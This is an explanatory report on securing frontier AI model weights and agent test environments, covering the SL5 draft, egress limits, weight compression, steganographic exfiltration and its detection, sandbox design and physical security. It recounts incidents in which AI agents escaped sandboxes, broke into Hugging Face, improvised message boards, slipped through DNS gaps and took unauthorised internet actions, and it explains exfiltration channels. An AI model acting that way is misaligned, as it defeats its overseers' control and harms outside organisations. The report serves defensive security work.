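*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the draft standard for RAND's highest security level, sets stricter requirements for accelerators in weight enclaves, the isolated subnetworks for every system with direct access to protected weights. These accelerators must protect the weights even if the host is hostile or someone attacks the hardware itself.

| Requirement | What the accelerator has to do | Control |
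|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Block the host from sensitive memory, using settings that the host can't change even with full privileges | SC-49 |
| Encrypted interconnects | Encrypt all data on links between chips, such as NVLink | SC-8(1) |
| Protected keys | Store encryption keys and a factory-installed identity where the host can't read them | SC-28(3) |
| Tamper protection | Resist or detect physical interference wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory | SR-9 |
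| Verified firmware | Accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and record what it started for attestation | SI-7(9), SI-7(10) |
| Signed code | Check a signature on everything it runs, down to the programs for individual operations | SI-7(15) |

Data must arrive encrypted, and the accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything. It may restore that access only after it has encrypted the results. Tamper protection can include erasing sensitive data when the chip detects an attack. The draft extends that protection to design and manufacture, because a backdoor built into the chip could bypass everything else in the table.

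According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs fall short of this in several ways. Their memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE, but the accelerator should control both. An independent study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), describes the same dependence, noting that the confidential virtual machine on the CPU has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU. An attack that breaks the CPU's protection, as TEE.fail does, can therefore undermine the GPU's protection too. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, which accelerators should withstand under the SL5 draft.

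Checking a signature on every operation still doesn't prevent a hostile host from combining permitted operations into a leak, which the draft calls a composition attack. For inference, an accelerator must be allowed to multiply a table of weights by some input and send results to the host. But multiplying a table by the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) returns the same table. A host that could choose the inputs and the order of operations could therefore extract the weights as if they were an ordinary result, with valid signatures throughout.

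One remedy is to approve whole sequences of operations. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, and the model's owner does not have to trust the CPU. Another remedy is to fuse many small operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or together with other permitted programs. A company could do this without waiting for a chipmaker, but its engineers would have more work whenever the model changed.

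Both methods suit inference fairly well because it repeats the same operations for every token. They don't suit research into a model's internal workings, because researchers constantly want to run something new. The draft lists as an open question whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

It is equally uncertain whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but new hardware security features take years to develop. The draft therefore tells companies to approach chipmakers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, since they can't add these features to chips they have already bought.

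## Limiting what can leave the network

A remote thief who gets past the protected hardware still has to send the weights out over the network. Limiting outgoing traffic, called egress, can slow the theft because a frontier model's weights are so large.

### Layers of egress control

If an intruder who controls a training server tries to upload a checkpoint to a rented machine elsewhere, a boundary firewall that denies outgoing connections by default will block the upload because no rule allows it. A training cluster can run with very few exceptions, but most clusters have some, such as rules for software updates or a cloud storage account, and an intruder will try those next.

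The operator can restrict each exception to a list of approved destinations, but this fails when attackers can also use one of them. Willison (2026) describes how the security firm Prompt Armor got files past such a list by having an AI agent upload them to Anthropic's service with an attacker's key.

A proxy is a server that makes outside connections on behalf of the machines behind it, which have no other route out. If those machines accept the proxy's certificate, it can decrypt their traffic and check more than the destination. For example, it can allow downloads from a software library but block uploads, or allow access only to the company's own storage account. The proxy can't read data that an intruder encrypted beforehand, and it may miss data hidden in a permitted request, such as in a web address.

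DNS lookups are easy to overlook, but they can carry stolen data out even if the firewall blocks every other connection. Before a machine connects to a website, it asks a DNS server for the site's numerical address, and that server may forward the request to a server run by the domain's owner. An intruder who owns a domain can put stolen data in the name being looked up and receive it at their own server. A name has at most 253 characters, enough for about 150 bytes of data, so a password fits in one lookup, while a terabyte would take nearly 7 billion. The operator can run an internal DNS server that answers only for approved names and block access to all other DNS servers. Data can still leave through an approved domain if outsiders can create names under it, as some cloud services allow.

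Content inspection examines the data itself. NIST's list of techniques, reprinted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, includes checking that traffic follows the expected format and rebuilding packet headers to remove anything hidden in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) discusses two simple filters for a model's written answers. One searches for suspicious patterns such as long strings of digits, but a thief can avoid these by turning numbers into words. The other uses a second language model to measure how surprising the text is, which catches gibberish, but a skilled thief can hide data in sentences that read normally.

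Volume accounting counts bytes for each server, user and destination without inspecting content. It therefore works on encrypted traffic, but it can miss a theft that is slow or spread across many servers. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send only 100 megabytes. Accounting also depends on a person or program reacting in time.

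A hardware rate limit is a link or device that can't carry data faster than a fixed speed, whatever software an intruder controls. It has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers. If each of 10,000 servers had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they could send out a terabyte in about 13 minutes. A rate limit does almost nothing to protect small secrets, such as encryption keys or a page of research notes.

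### How long a copy takes

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposed limiting uploads so tightly that a thief couldn't get the weights out even after taking full control of the inference servers. The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the bandwidth the thief can use without being stopped.

A model with a trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each weight is stored in one byte. (The earlier training example used two bytes.) At 1 gigabit per second, a thief needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy the model out of the network. Storing each weight in four bits halves the time, and a thief can compress the weights much further.

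| Usable bandwidth | 8 bits per weight (1 TB) | 4 bits per weight (500 GB) | 1.15 bits per weight (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days | 13 days |

The last column is based on *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief only needs a file they can repair later. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries from a shared table, then did the same for the remaining errors. They then unpacked the compressed model and trained it briefly to restore its abilities.

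They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

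The results for larger models are less clear. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They based their highest figure, a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. These results don't show how far a trillion-weight model could be compressed, but a company that bases its limit on outgoing data on the size of its stored model file is probably overestimating its protection.

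Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger. Hiding a mark in each server's copy of the weights takes fewer resources, and the mark could later be used to identify the server a stolen model came from. The mark survived further training, but the researchers didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

### A limit on a public service

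A public inference service can't set its limit below the amount of data its customers need. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a service runs 100,000 streams of text at once, each producing 50 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token. It would send out 20 megabytes (160 megabits) per second, or 1 terabyte of legitimate output in about 14 hours. A thief whose hidden data made up 1% of the output would need about 58 days to steal 1 terabyte, or a little over 8 days to steal the version at 1.15 bits per weight.

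A thief can smuggle out data much faster in images and sound than in text. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who runs 200,000 customer accounts and hides data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. The thief is stealing a model with 1.8 trillion two-byte weights, compressed 32-fold. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the theft takes about 188 days. Adding one image a day per account cuts that to less than four days.

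They assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With text alone, the thief would succeed about 83% of the time with the compressed model. Without compression, the theft would take more than 16 years and succeed about 0.2% of the time. These probabilities depend on the assumed detection rate, which stays the same in their calculation however much the thief sends. The comparison between text and images is more useful, and it supports another of their suggestions, to generate images and speech on separate servers so that the ones holding the language model only have to send text.

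The operator can also compress the text before it crosses the boundary and lower the limit on outgoing data. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, took up this idea two years after Greenblatt's proposal. Even sending token numbers instead of letters would cut the 4 bytes in the example roughly in half, because 17 bits are enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of 100,000. Servers outside the boundary can turn the numbers back into text.

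According to one reply to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a core assumption is that a company's total output and its weights are similar in size. This doesn't hold for a popular service that sends out many times its model's size in data every week, so its rate limit will mainly stop fast, crude thefts.

### The hard limit in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft avoids much of this problem because its network has no public users. Its version of NIST control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires a hardware limit on how fast data can leave each weight enclave, which must hold even if nobody detects the theft. Companies must also add monitoring, including for hidden data, but the draft treats the hardware as the final safeguard.

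The rule depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the company needs other controls. To keep the output small, the draft suggests moving systems that exchange a lot of data into the enclave, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and sending out summaries instead of full results.

The draft tells companies to set the limit based on the model's size and the attackers they expect. It gives no number and lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. NIST's control also calls for regular exfiltration tests, but the draft doesn't specify how often to run them.

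By the earlier arithmetic, a company that wants a one-terabyte copy to take a year has to limit the enclave's outbound traffic to roughly 250 kilobits per second, enough for about 160 text streams at the speed assumed above. If the company expects a thief to compress the model to 1.15 bits per weight, the limit falls to about 36 kilobits per second, or some 23 streams. That might be enough for a research group, but not for a public service. A thief who got into several enclaves holding the same model could take a different part from each, so the company would have to divide the limit among the enclaves.

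Large legitimate transfers have to leave on encrypted physical media. This would be a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites, because the sites normally exchange gradients constantly. One speculative workaround in the draft is for staff to carry the updates between sites once a day.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer limiting outgoing traffic. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its model weights. The controls cap how fast data can leave, and security systems can block a flow when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits "over time" to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected.

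So in 2025 the protection still depended on detecting the theft, unlike the hard limit in the SL5 draft. Anthropic described the controls as experimental in its full report and gave no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also reported that setting limits required its engineers to find out what data was leaving their systems and why, which helped them detect intrusions.

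The controls are among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic committed to maintain or improve in July 2026. The size of the limit still does not seem to be public. In 2025 the company described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it might one day need. It has since prototyped its main workflows under air-gapped conditions, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose. It plans to run inference systems in isolated environments soon.

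### One-way links

A data diode lets data pass in only one direction because the hardware for the other direction is missing. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software change can make the sensor transmit.

Ordinary connections don't work over a one-way link, because TCP, the protocol most of them use, waits for the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. A proxy on the sending side therefore accepts the file and sends the confirmations itself. It then sends the file across the link with extra data for correcting errors, and a second proxy reassembles it on the far side. The sending side gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact, so operators may send important files more than once.

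An inward-pointing data diode suits a training cluster well. It lets datasets and software in but gives an intruder no way to send anything back over the same link. It doesn't check what it carries, so malware can still enter and do damage. The finished model has to leave by another path, which the company needs to guard separately.

A data diode pointing outwards can send logs to a monitoring centre while blocking commands from outside. This protects the cluster from interference but doesn't prevent theft, since an intruder can send model weights out along with the logs.

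An inference service must receive prompts and send answers, so it would need a diode for each direction. The weights could then leave through the outward diode, but the operator can make that link very slow. A serial cable running at 115,200 bits per second would take about 2.2 years to carry 1 terabyte, or nearly four months for the copy at 1.15 bits per weight. However, the cable could carry only about 70 of the text streams assumed above.

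### Recomputing the answers

A compromised server can hide data in the permitted output of a public service, a technique called steganography. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next token, and the server can choose among them so that the choices encode part of the weights. An accomplice with a normal customer account then collects the answers and decodes them.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this. The software that chooses tokens generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should give nearly the same answer. The service logs all three with each answer, and a separate verification server later recomputes a random sample of the answers. This takes less compute than generating them again, because the verifier can process a finished text in one pass and calculate which token the seed gives at every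 position.

The match is never perfect because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many requests they handle at once. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could change in this way. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data among those tokens, so the verifier scores each token by how well rounding could explain it.

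Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts. With the check in place, hidden data could use less than 0.5% of the capacity of Qwen3-30B-A3B's output, which slows a thief more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. For the illustrative service above, the time would rise from 14 hours to about 116 days, though a copy at 1.15 bits per weight would take only 17 days.

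The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, but its introduction gives 0.01%. The service above produces 5 million tokens per second. If the operator rechecked 1% of them, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 500 false alarms per second, and a 0.01% rate would produce 5.

The bound also requires that the attacker does not control the verification server, cannot alter the logs or predict which answers will be checked, and has no other channel, such as the timing of replies. The verification server holds its own copy of the weights, so the company has another machine to protect. The method also seems hard to combine with the fully encrypted prompts described in the previous section, because the verifier has to read the prompts.

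Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It went off on nearly every stream of innocent answers and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

Their own detector examines whole answers. Between 41% and 87% of innocent answers contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of theft. A mismatch is harder to explain by rounding when the top two tokens were far from tied. The detector first measures how often such mismatches occur in trusted traffic. It then keeps a running score that rises when they become more frequent than expected, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm is mathematically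 guaranteed to stay below 1%, however long the detector runs, provided that the traffic continues to resemble the trusted traffic. A thief who picks unusual prompts could break that condition.

The detector caught every simulated attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A thief who knows the seed can use only near-ties, which is slower but much harder to detect. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught such a thief leaking 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built these tests by resampling recorded answers, which is weaker evidence than a long trial on live traffic.

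At 0.030 bits per token, the example service would take well over a year and a half to leak 1 terabyte of weights, or about three months if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which a single stream produces in less than three minutes.

Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, has built a prototype that runs on its live inference service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. The company has not said how much hidden data the prototype would let through.

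## Networks for testing and running AI agents

The defences described so far mostly assume that an intruder has taken over a machine or account. An AI agent can cause similar trouble without an intruder, because it needs a computer to run code that no person has reviewed.

### A tenant without a fixed program

An operator can watch an ordinary program for a week and write rules that match its connections, but nobody can list an agent's connections in advance because it writes new code for every task. If its usual route fails, the agent may try any other route that is open.

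Newer models keep trying for longer when they are blocked. OpenAI describes an internal test in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After an hour it found a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment for running its code, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point, so the sandbox may have seemed more secure than it was.

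Impossible tasks put more pressure on the network boundary. In July 2026 OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. It includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Those tasks are 22% of the set but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. An operator can reduce that pressure by checking that every task has a solution, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do.

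### A contained environment

A model's weights can stay on inference servers outside the sandbox, while a separate program passes the model's commands to the sandbox and returns the results. This keeps untested code away from the weights. The SL5 draft likewise places experiments run by models outside its weight enclaves.

The operator creates a fresh virtual machine for each task and deletes it afterwards, so that one agent can't leave files or malicious code for the next. A container provides weaker isolation because it shares the host's kernel. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

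A new sandbox machine starts with no outbound network access. Anthropic's rules for cyber tests allow one outside connection, to the model's API, and require testers to store the API keys outside the sandbox. OpenAI enforces its network rules in both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, so that if one layer has a flaw, the other still restricts traffic.

An agent that writes software also needs software packages, which a local mirror can supply. But if the mirror fetches missing packages on request, it needs an internet connection and becomes a possible route out of the sandbox. It is safer to have a separate system fill the mirror and give the sandboxes read-only access. A shared store that agents can write to also lets data pass between sandboxes that the network separates.

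For web research, the operator can provide a stored copy of the web. The copy must leave out the answers to the test. In September, an OpenAI agent found a benchmark's questions and scoring program in such a copy. A cyber test also needs targets to attack, which can be invented companies and servers on a simulated internet. In one of Anthropic's tests, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Designers can avoid this by using name endings such as ".test", which are reserved and never assigned to real sites.

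Agents that do real work need access to systems such as a company's code or email. A broker outside the sandbox can hold the password, check each request against the task and add the password only to requests it approves, so the agent's code never has a password to copy. The broker can also restrict what an approved connection does. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. A broker with a list of permitted recipients would have blocked the copies if the agent had run the scripts.

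Logs, monitoring and agent shutdown controls belong on systems that the sandbox can't reach. Anthropic uses a classifier trained to recognise attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks these attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

### OpenAI's package store

Before July 2026, OpenAI's design had several of these features. Each agent ran in its own container, some with no internet access and others with limited browsing through a controlled cache. To avoid contacting public sites, the agents got packages from an internal installation of Artifactory, a commercial package store, and many of the agents shared one password for it.

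Agents bypassed this boundary by exploiting flaws in the store unknown to its maker. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator control over a Kubernetes cluster. On 19 July agents also gained administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI, where they created public entry points that may have exposed part of the company's internal network to the internet.

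Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI missed several warnings. In May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, blocked the known flaw and removed the shared password from new jobs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

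The responders had repaired a flaw but still let sandboxes reach a shared service that could lead outside. After the break-in, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing traffic from these sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from the environment. In the longer term, it plans to bar high-risk jobs from reaching the internet even indirectly, apart from a cached service for specific tasks, and to put the network rules where a job can't change them. It also plans to add decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research.

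OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but staff did receive alerts in June and early July, and the tests continued. Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). The account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

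### Tests with an open connection

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems. The models were taking cyber tests in an outside company's environment. Their prompts told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Mythos 5, noted in its reasoning that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

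The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office to Anthropic. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic writes that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents. That is fair regarding the open connection, since another company ran the environment. But Anthropic had supplied models with reduced safeguards, relied largely on that one configuration, and generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

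Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Testers should check the network settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic by default on its own clusters, as part of the wider hardening that began in April. In September it reported adding a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

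The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately allowed internet access in some of its cyber tests. Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These tests had no technical boundary, so they depended on the agents respecting their permissions. The agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet, and according to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. For future tests that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its scope.

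Models from Google DeepMind and Meta have also been involved in breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The article doesn't describe the boundaries or the faults, so these cases add little about network design. According to a LessWrong comment under the question *Could the initial sandbox escape (via the Artifactory caching proxy) have been detected with better network monitoring?*, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) ran Anthropic's tests and also tests models for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A forum comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, one mistake in Irregular's standard set-up could affect several developers.

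### The DNS gap of 20 September

Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent reached the live internet during a training run. OpenAI had intended it to use only a stored copy of the web. A proxy blocked the agent's direct request to an outside chatbot, but the agent got through a gap in the DNS filtering, which OpenAI described as a configuration error. It sent the chatbot at least 20 questions.

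The known damage was slight, but the incident undermined OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the run was safe. The safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). Monitoring detected this one, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the automatic stop failed, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run by hand, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI added that its training already penalised this behaviour correctly, so the penalty could not replace a closed network.

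OpenAI restricted DNS queries, abandoned training of that model and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It was the company's second pause in about two months. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its strengthened environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes these environments as offline and protected by several layers. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source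 software, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew that the error was a security risk, but had not released a new version, so a fully updated sandbox could still have contained the flaw.

OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found and reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a hidden route that takes more skill to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards,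 but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### The tests that stayed contained

The incidents are good reasons to block indirect routes as well as direct ones, check the network before each run and rehearse the emergency stop. They don't show how often a boundary holds, because companies mostly publish failures, and only those they have noticed.

Even the number of failures is uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 cases public. No court has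 tested these claims. No company seems to have published the total number of comparable runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and reported that models had used several misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. The boundary may have held, the models may not have tried hard to cross it, or the monitors may have missed a breach.

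Even a large number of runs without an escape gives limited assurance. If 1,000 runs produce no escape, the escape rate is probably below about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), provided that the runs are independent and the monitors miss nothing. At a rate of 0.3%, another 100,000 runs would produce about 300 escapes. Runs aren't independent if agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did in July.

Results also don't transfer easily between tests and products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. A sandbox that holds such an agent may therefore never have faced a serious escape attempt. An operator would learn more from runs in which an agent tried to escape, with a record of which layer stopped it.

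## Buildings, emissions, people and supply chain

Sandboxes, firewalls and rate limits control only the traffic that passes through them, so someone with physical access to the equipment can often bypass all three.

Many switches assign a server to a zone based on the port its cable is plugged into. A technician who moves one cable can therefore put a research server in the inference zone, by mistake or on purpose, unless the operator checks that each device is on the correct port, as Oracle does. Someone who fits a tap to an optical fibre can copy unencrypted gradients or RDMA keys while the logs look normal. An altered server could contain a small cellular modem that lets an intruder connect from outside, bypassing the firewall.

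Physically taking a drive is probably the simplest way to steal data. An outgoing limit of 250 kilobits per second makes copying one terabyte over the network take about a year, but a person could carry a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes, equivalent to about 13 gigabits per second. Encrypting the drive helps only if the thief can't also get the key.

### From the fence to the rack

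US intelligence agencies have strict rules for rooms where staff handle especially sensitive intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the policy, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adapts part of these rules for AI companies, with the company's own security officer approving the rooms instead of a government official.

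The draft divides sites into red and black zones. Any system with a network path to protected weights or secrets must be in a red zone, and a black zone has no such path. Both can be in the same building. The rule applies to desks as well as servers, so a researcher who uses the protected network from a San Francisco office has to sit in a red zone there and can't log in from home.

To reach the red zone, a visitor passes a fence, the building's entrance and a controlled area around the zone. These outer layers give guards more chances to notice an intruder early. The red zone's entrance is a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, where the visitor has to prove their identity in more than one way and sensors check that nobody has slipped in behind them.

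Inside, at least two people with the highest clearance must be present. Everyone else, including repair staff from the equipment maker, needs a cleared escort the whole time, and the company logs what they do.

The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes and air ducts. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them. The walls must also muffle speech. Soundproofing doesn't protect weights, but RAND notes that research ideas can leak through conversations and visible screens, so soundproofing matters more in offices than in noisy server halls. The draft lets companies choose which ICD 705 rules to apply, depending on whether they fear only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the loss of know-how.

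Alarms cover the entrances and detect movement inside. Guards have to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. The 5-minute rule presumably applies to a hall of running servers, since staff can't lock a working cluster in approved containers. A prepared thief could still remove several drives in that time, so the guards also need to stop people on the way out.

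The draft forbids wireless devices, microphones and video-conferencing equipment in red zones. Staff must remove or disable the wireless parts of any computer they bring in. Traffic from a weight enclave may leave the red zone only through protected cabling, which means hardened conduit or cables with alarms. US rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft also requires it for encrypted traffic. A company can run such cabling between neighbouring buildings, but hardly between cities.

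### Signals through the air and the power lines

Electronic equipment gives off signals that its designers never intended. Changing currents produce radio waves, and a chip draws more or less power depending on what it is doing. TEMPEST is the US government's code name for the study of these leaks and the defences against them. In 1985, the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that an antenna outside a building could pick up a screen's emissions and reconstruct the picture, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) recounts. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk.)

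Metal shielding absorbs and reflects radio waves. Power conditioning filters out small fluctuations that could reveal a computer's work to someone monitoring the supply line. The SL5 draft requires both for red zones. It also requires shielded racks for the systems that process protected models in weight enclaves. These racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

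A millimetre of steel easily achieves this at the higher frequencies. But AI racks need openings for large volumes of air, thick power cables and many optical fibres, and each opening can leak. MIRI notes that these openings complicate meeting the 100-decibel specification, and the draft leaves open whether a weaker specification would be enough.

An attacker whose software already runs on a machine can also make it transmit data deliberately. MIRI cites the BitJabber experiment, in which a program used ordinary computer memory as a radio transmitter. It sent 300,000 bits per second to a receiver right beside it and 100,000 through a concrete wall 15 centimetres thick. At the lower rate, a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years to leak, or a little over four months if the attacker compressed them to 1.15 bits per weight. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than 3 milliseconds.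 In another experiment, software varied a processor's power use to send 1,000 bits per second through the power line, which would leak the same key in about a quarter of a second.

Filters reduce the leak through power lines but don't stop it, because they have to let through the power and other low frequencies. The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits a channel with a bandwidth of *B* hertz to *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second, where *S*/*N* is the ratio of the signal's power to the noise power. In MIRI's example, a filter passes a 10,000-hertz band, so one cable could carry up to 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, or about 66,600 if it is a hundred times stronger. The 64 power cables that feed a group of eight racks could together carry between 0.64 and 4.3 megabits per second. These are theoretical limits, and a real attacker would probably achieve much less.

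Little is publicly known about how much information AI accelerators leak through signals such as power use. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, judges that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against attacks that exploit these leaks. It adds that independent researchers struggle to study the chips because their designs are secret. Published measurements from large clusters seem to be scarce. Thousands of similar chips in one hall may drown out each other's signals, but a training job makes them work in step, which may make their combined power use easier to read.

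For now, stealing keys through emissions looks much more realistic than stealing whole models. Emissions seem to be mainly a concern for companies that expect state attackers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that common security standards rarely recommend sufficient emission controls outside classified sites.

### Power and cooling as a way in

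Pumps, chillers, generators and electrical switches have their own controllers, which staff usually supervise through a building management system. The Lava Labs list of AI data-centre risks reported by SecurityWeek includes insecure facility management systems. An intruder who gets into one could stop a training run by shutting off cooling or power, without access to any server.

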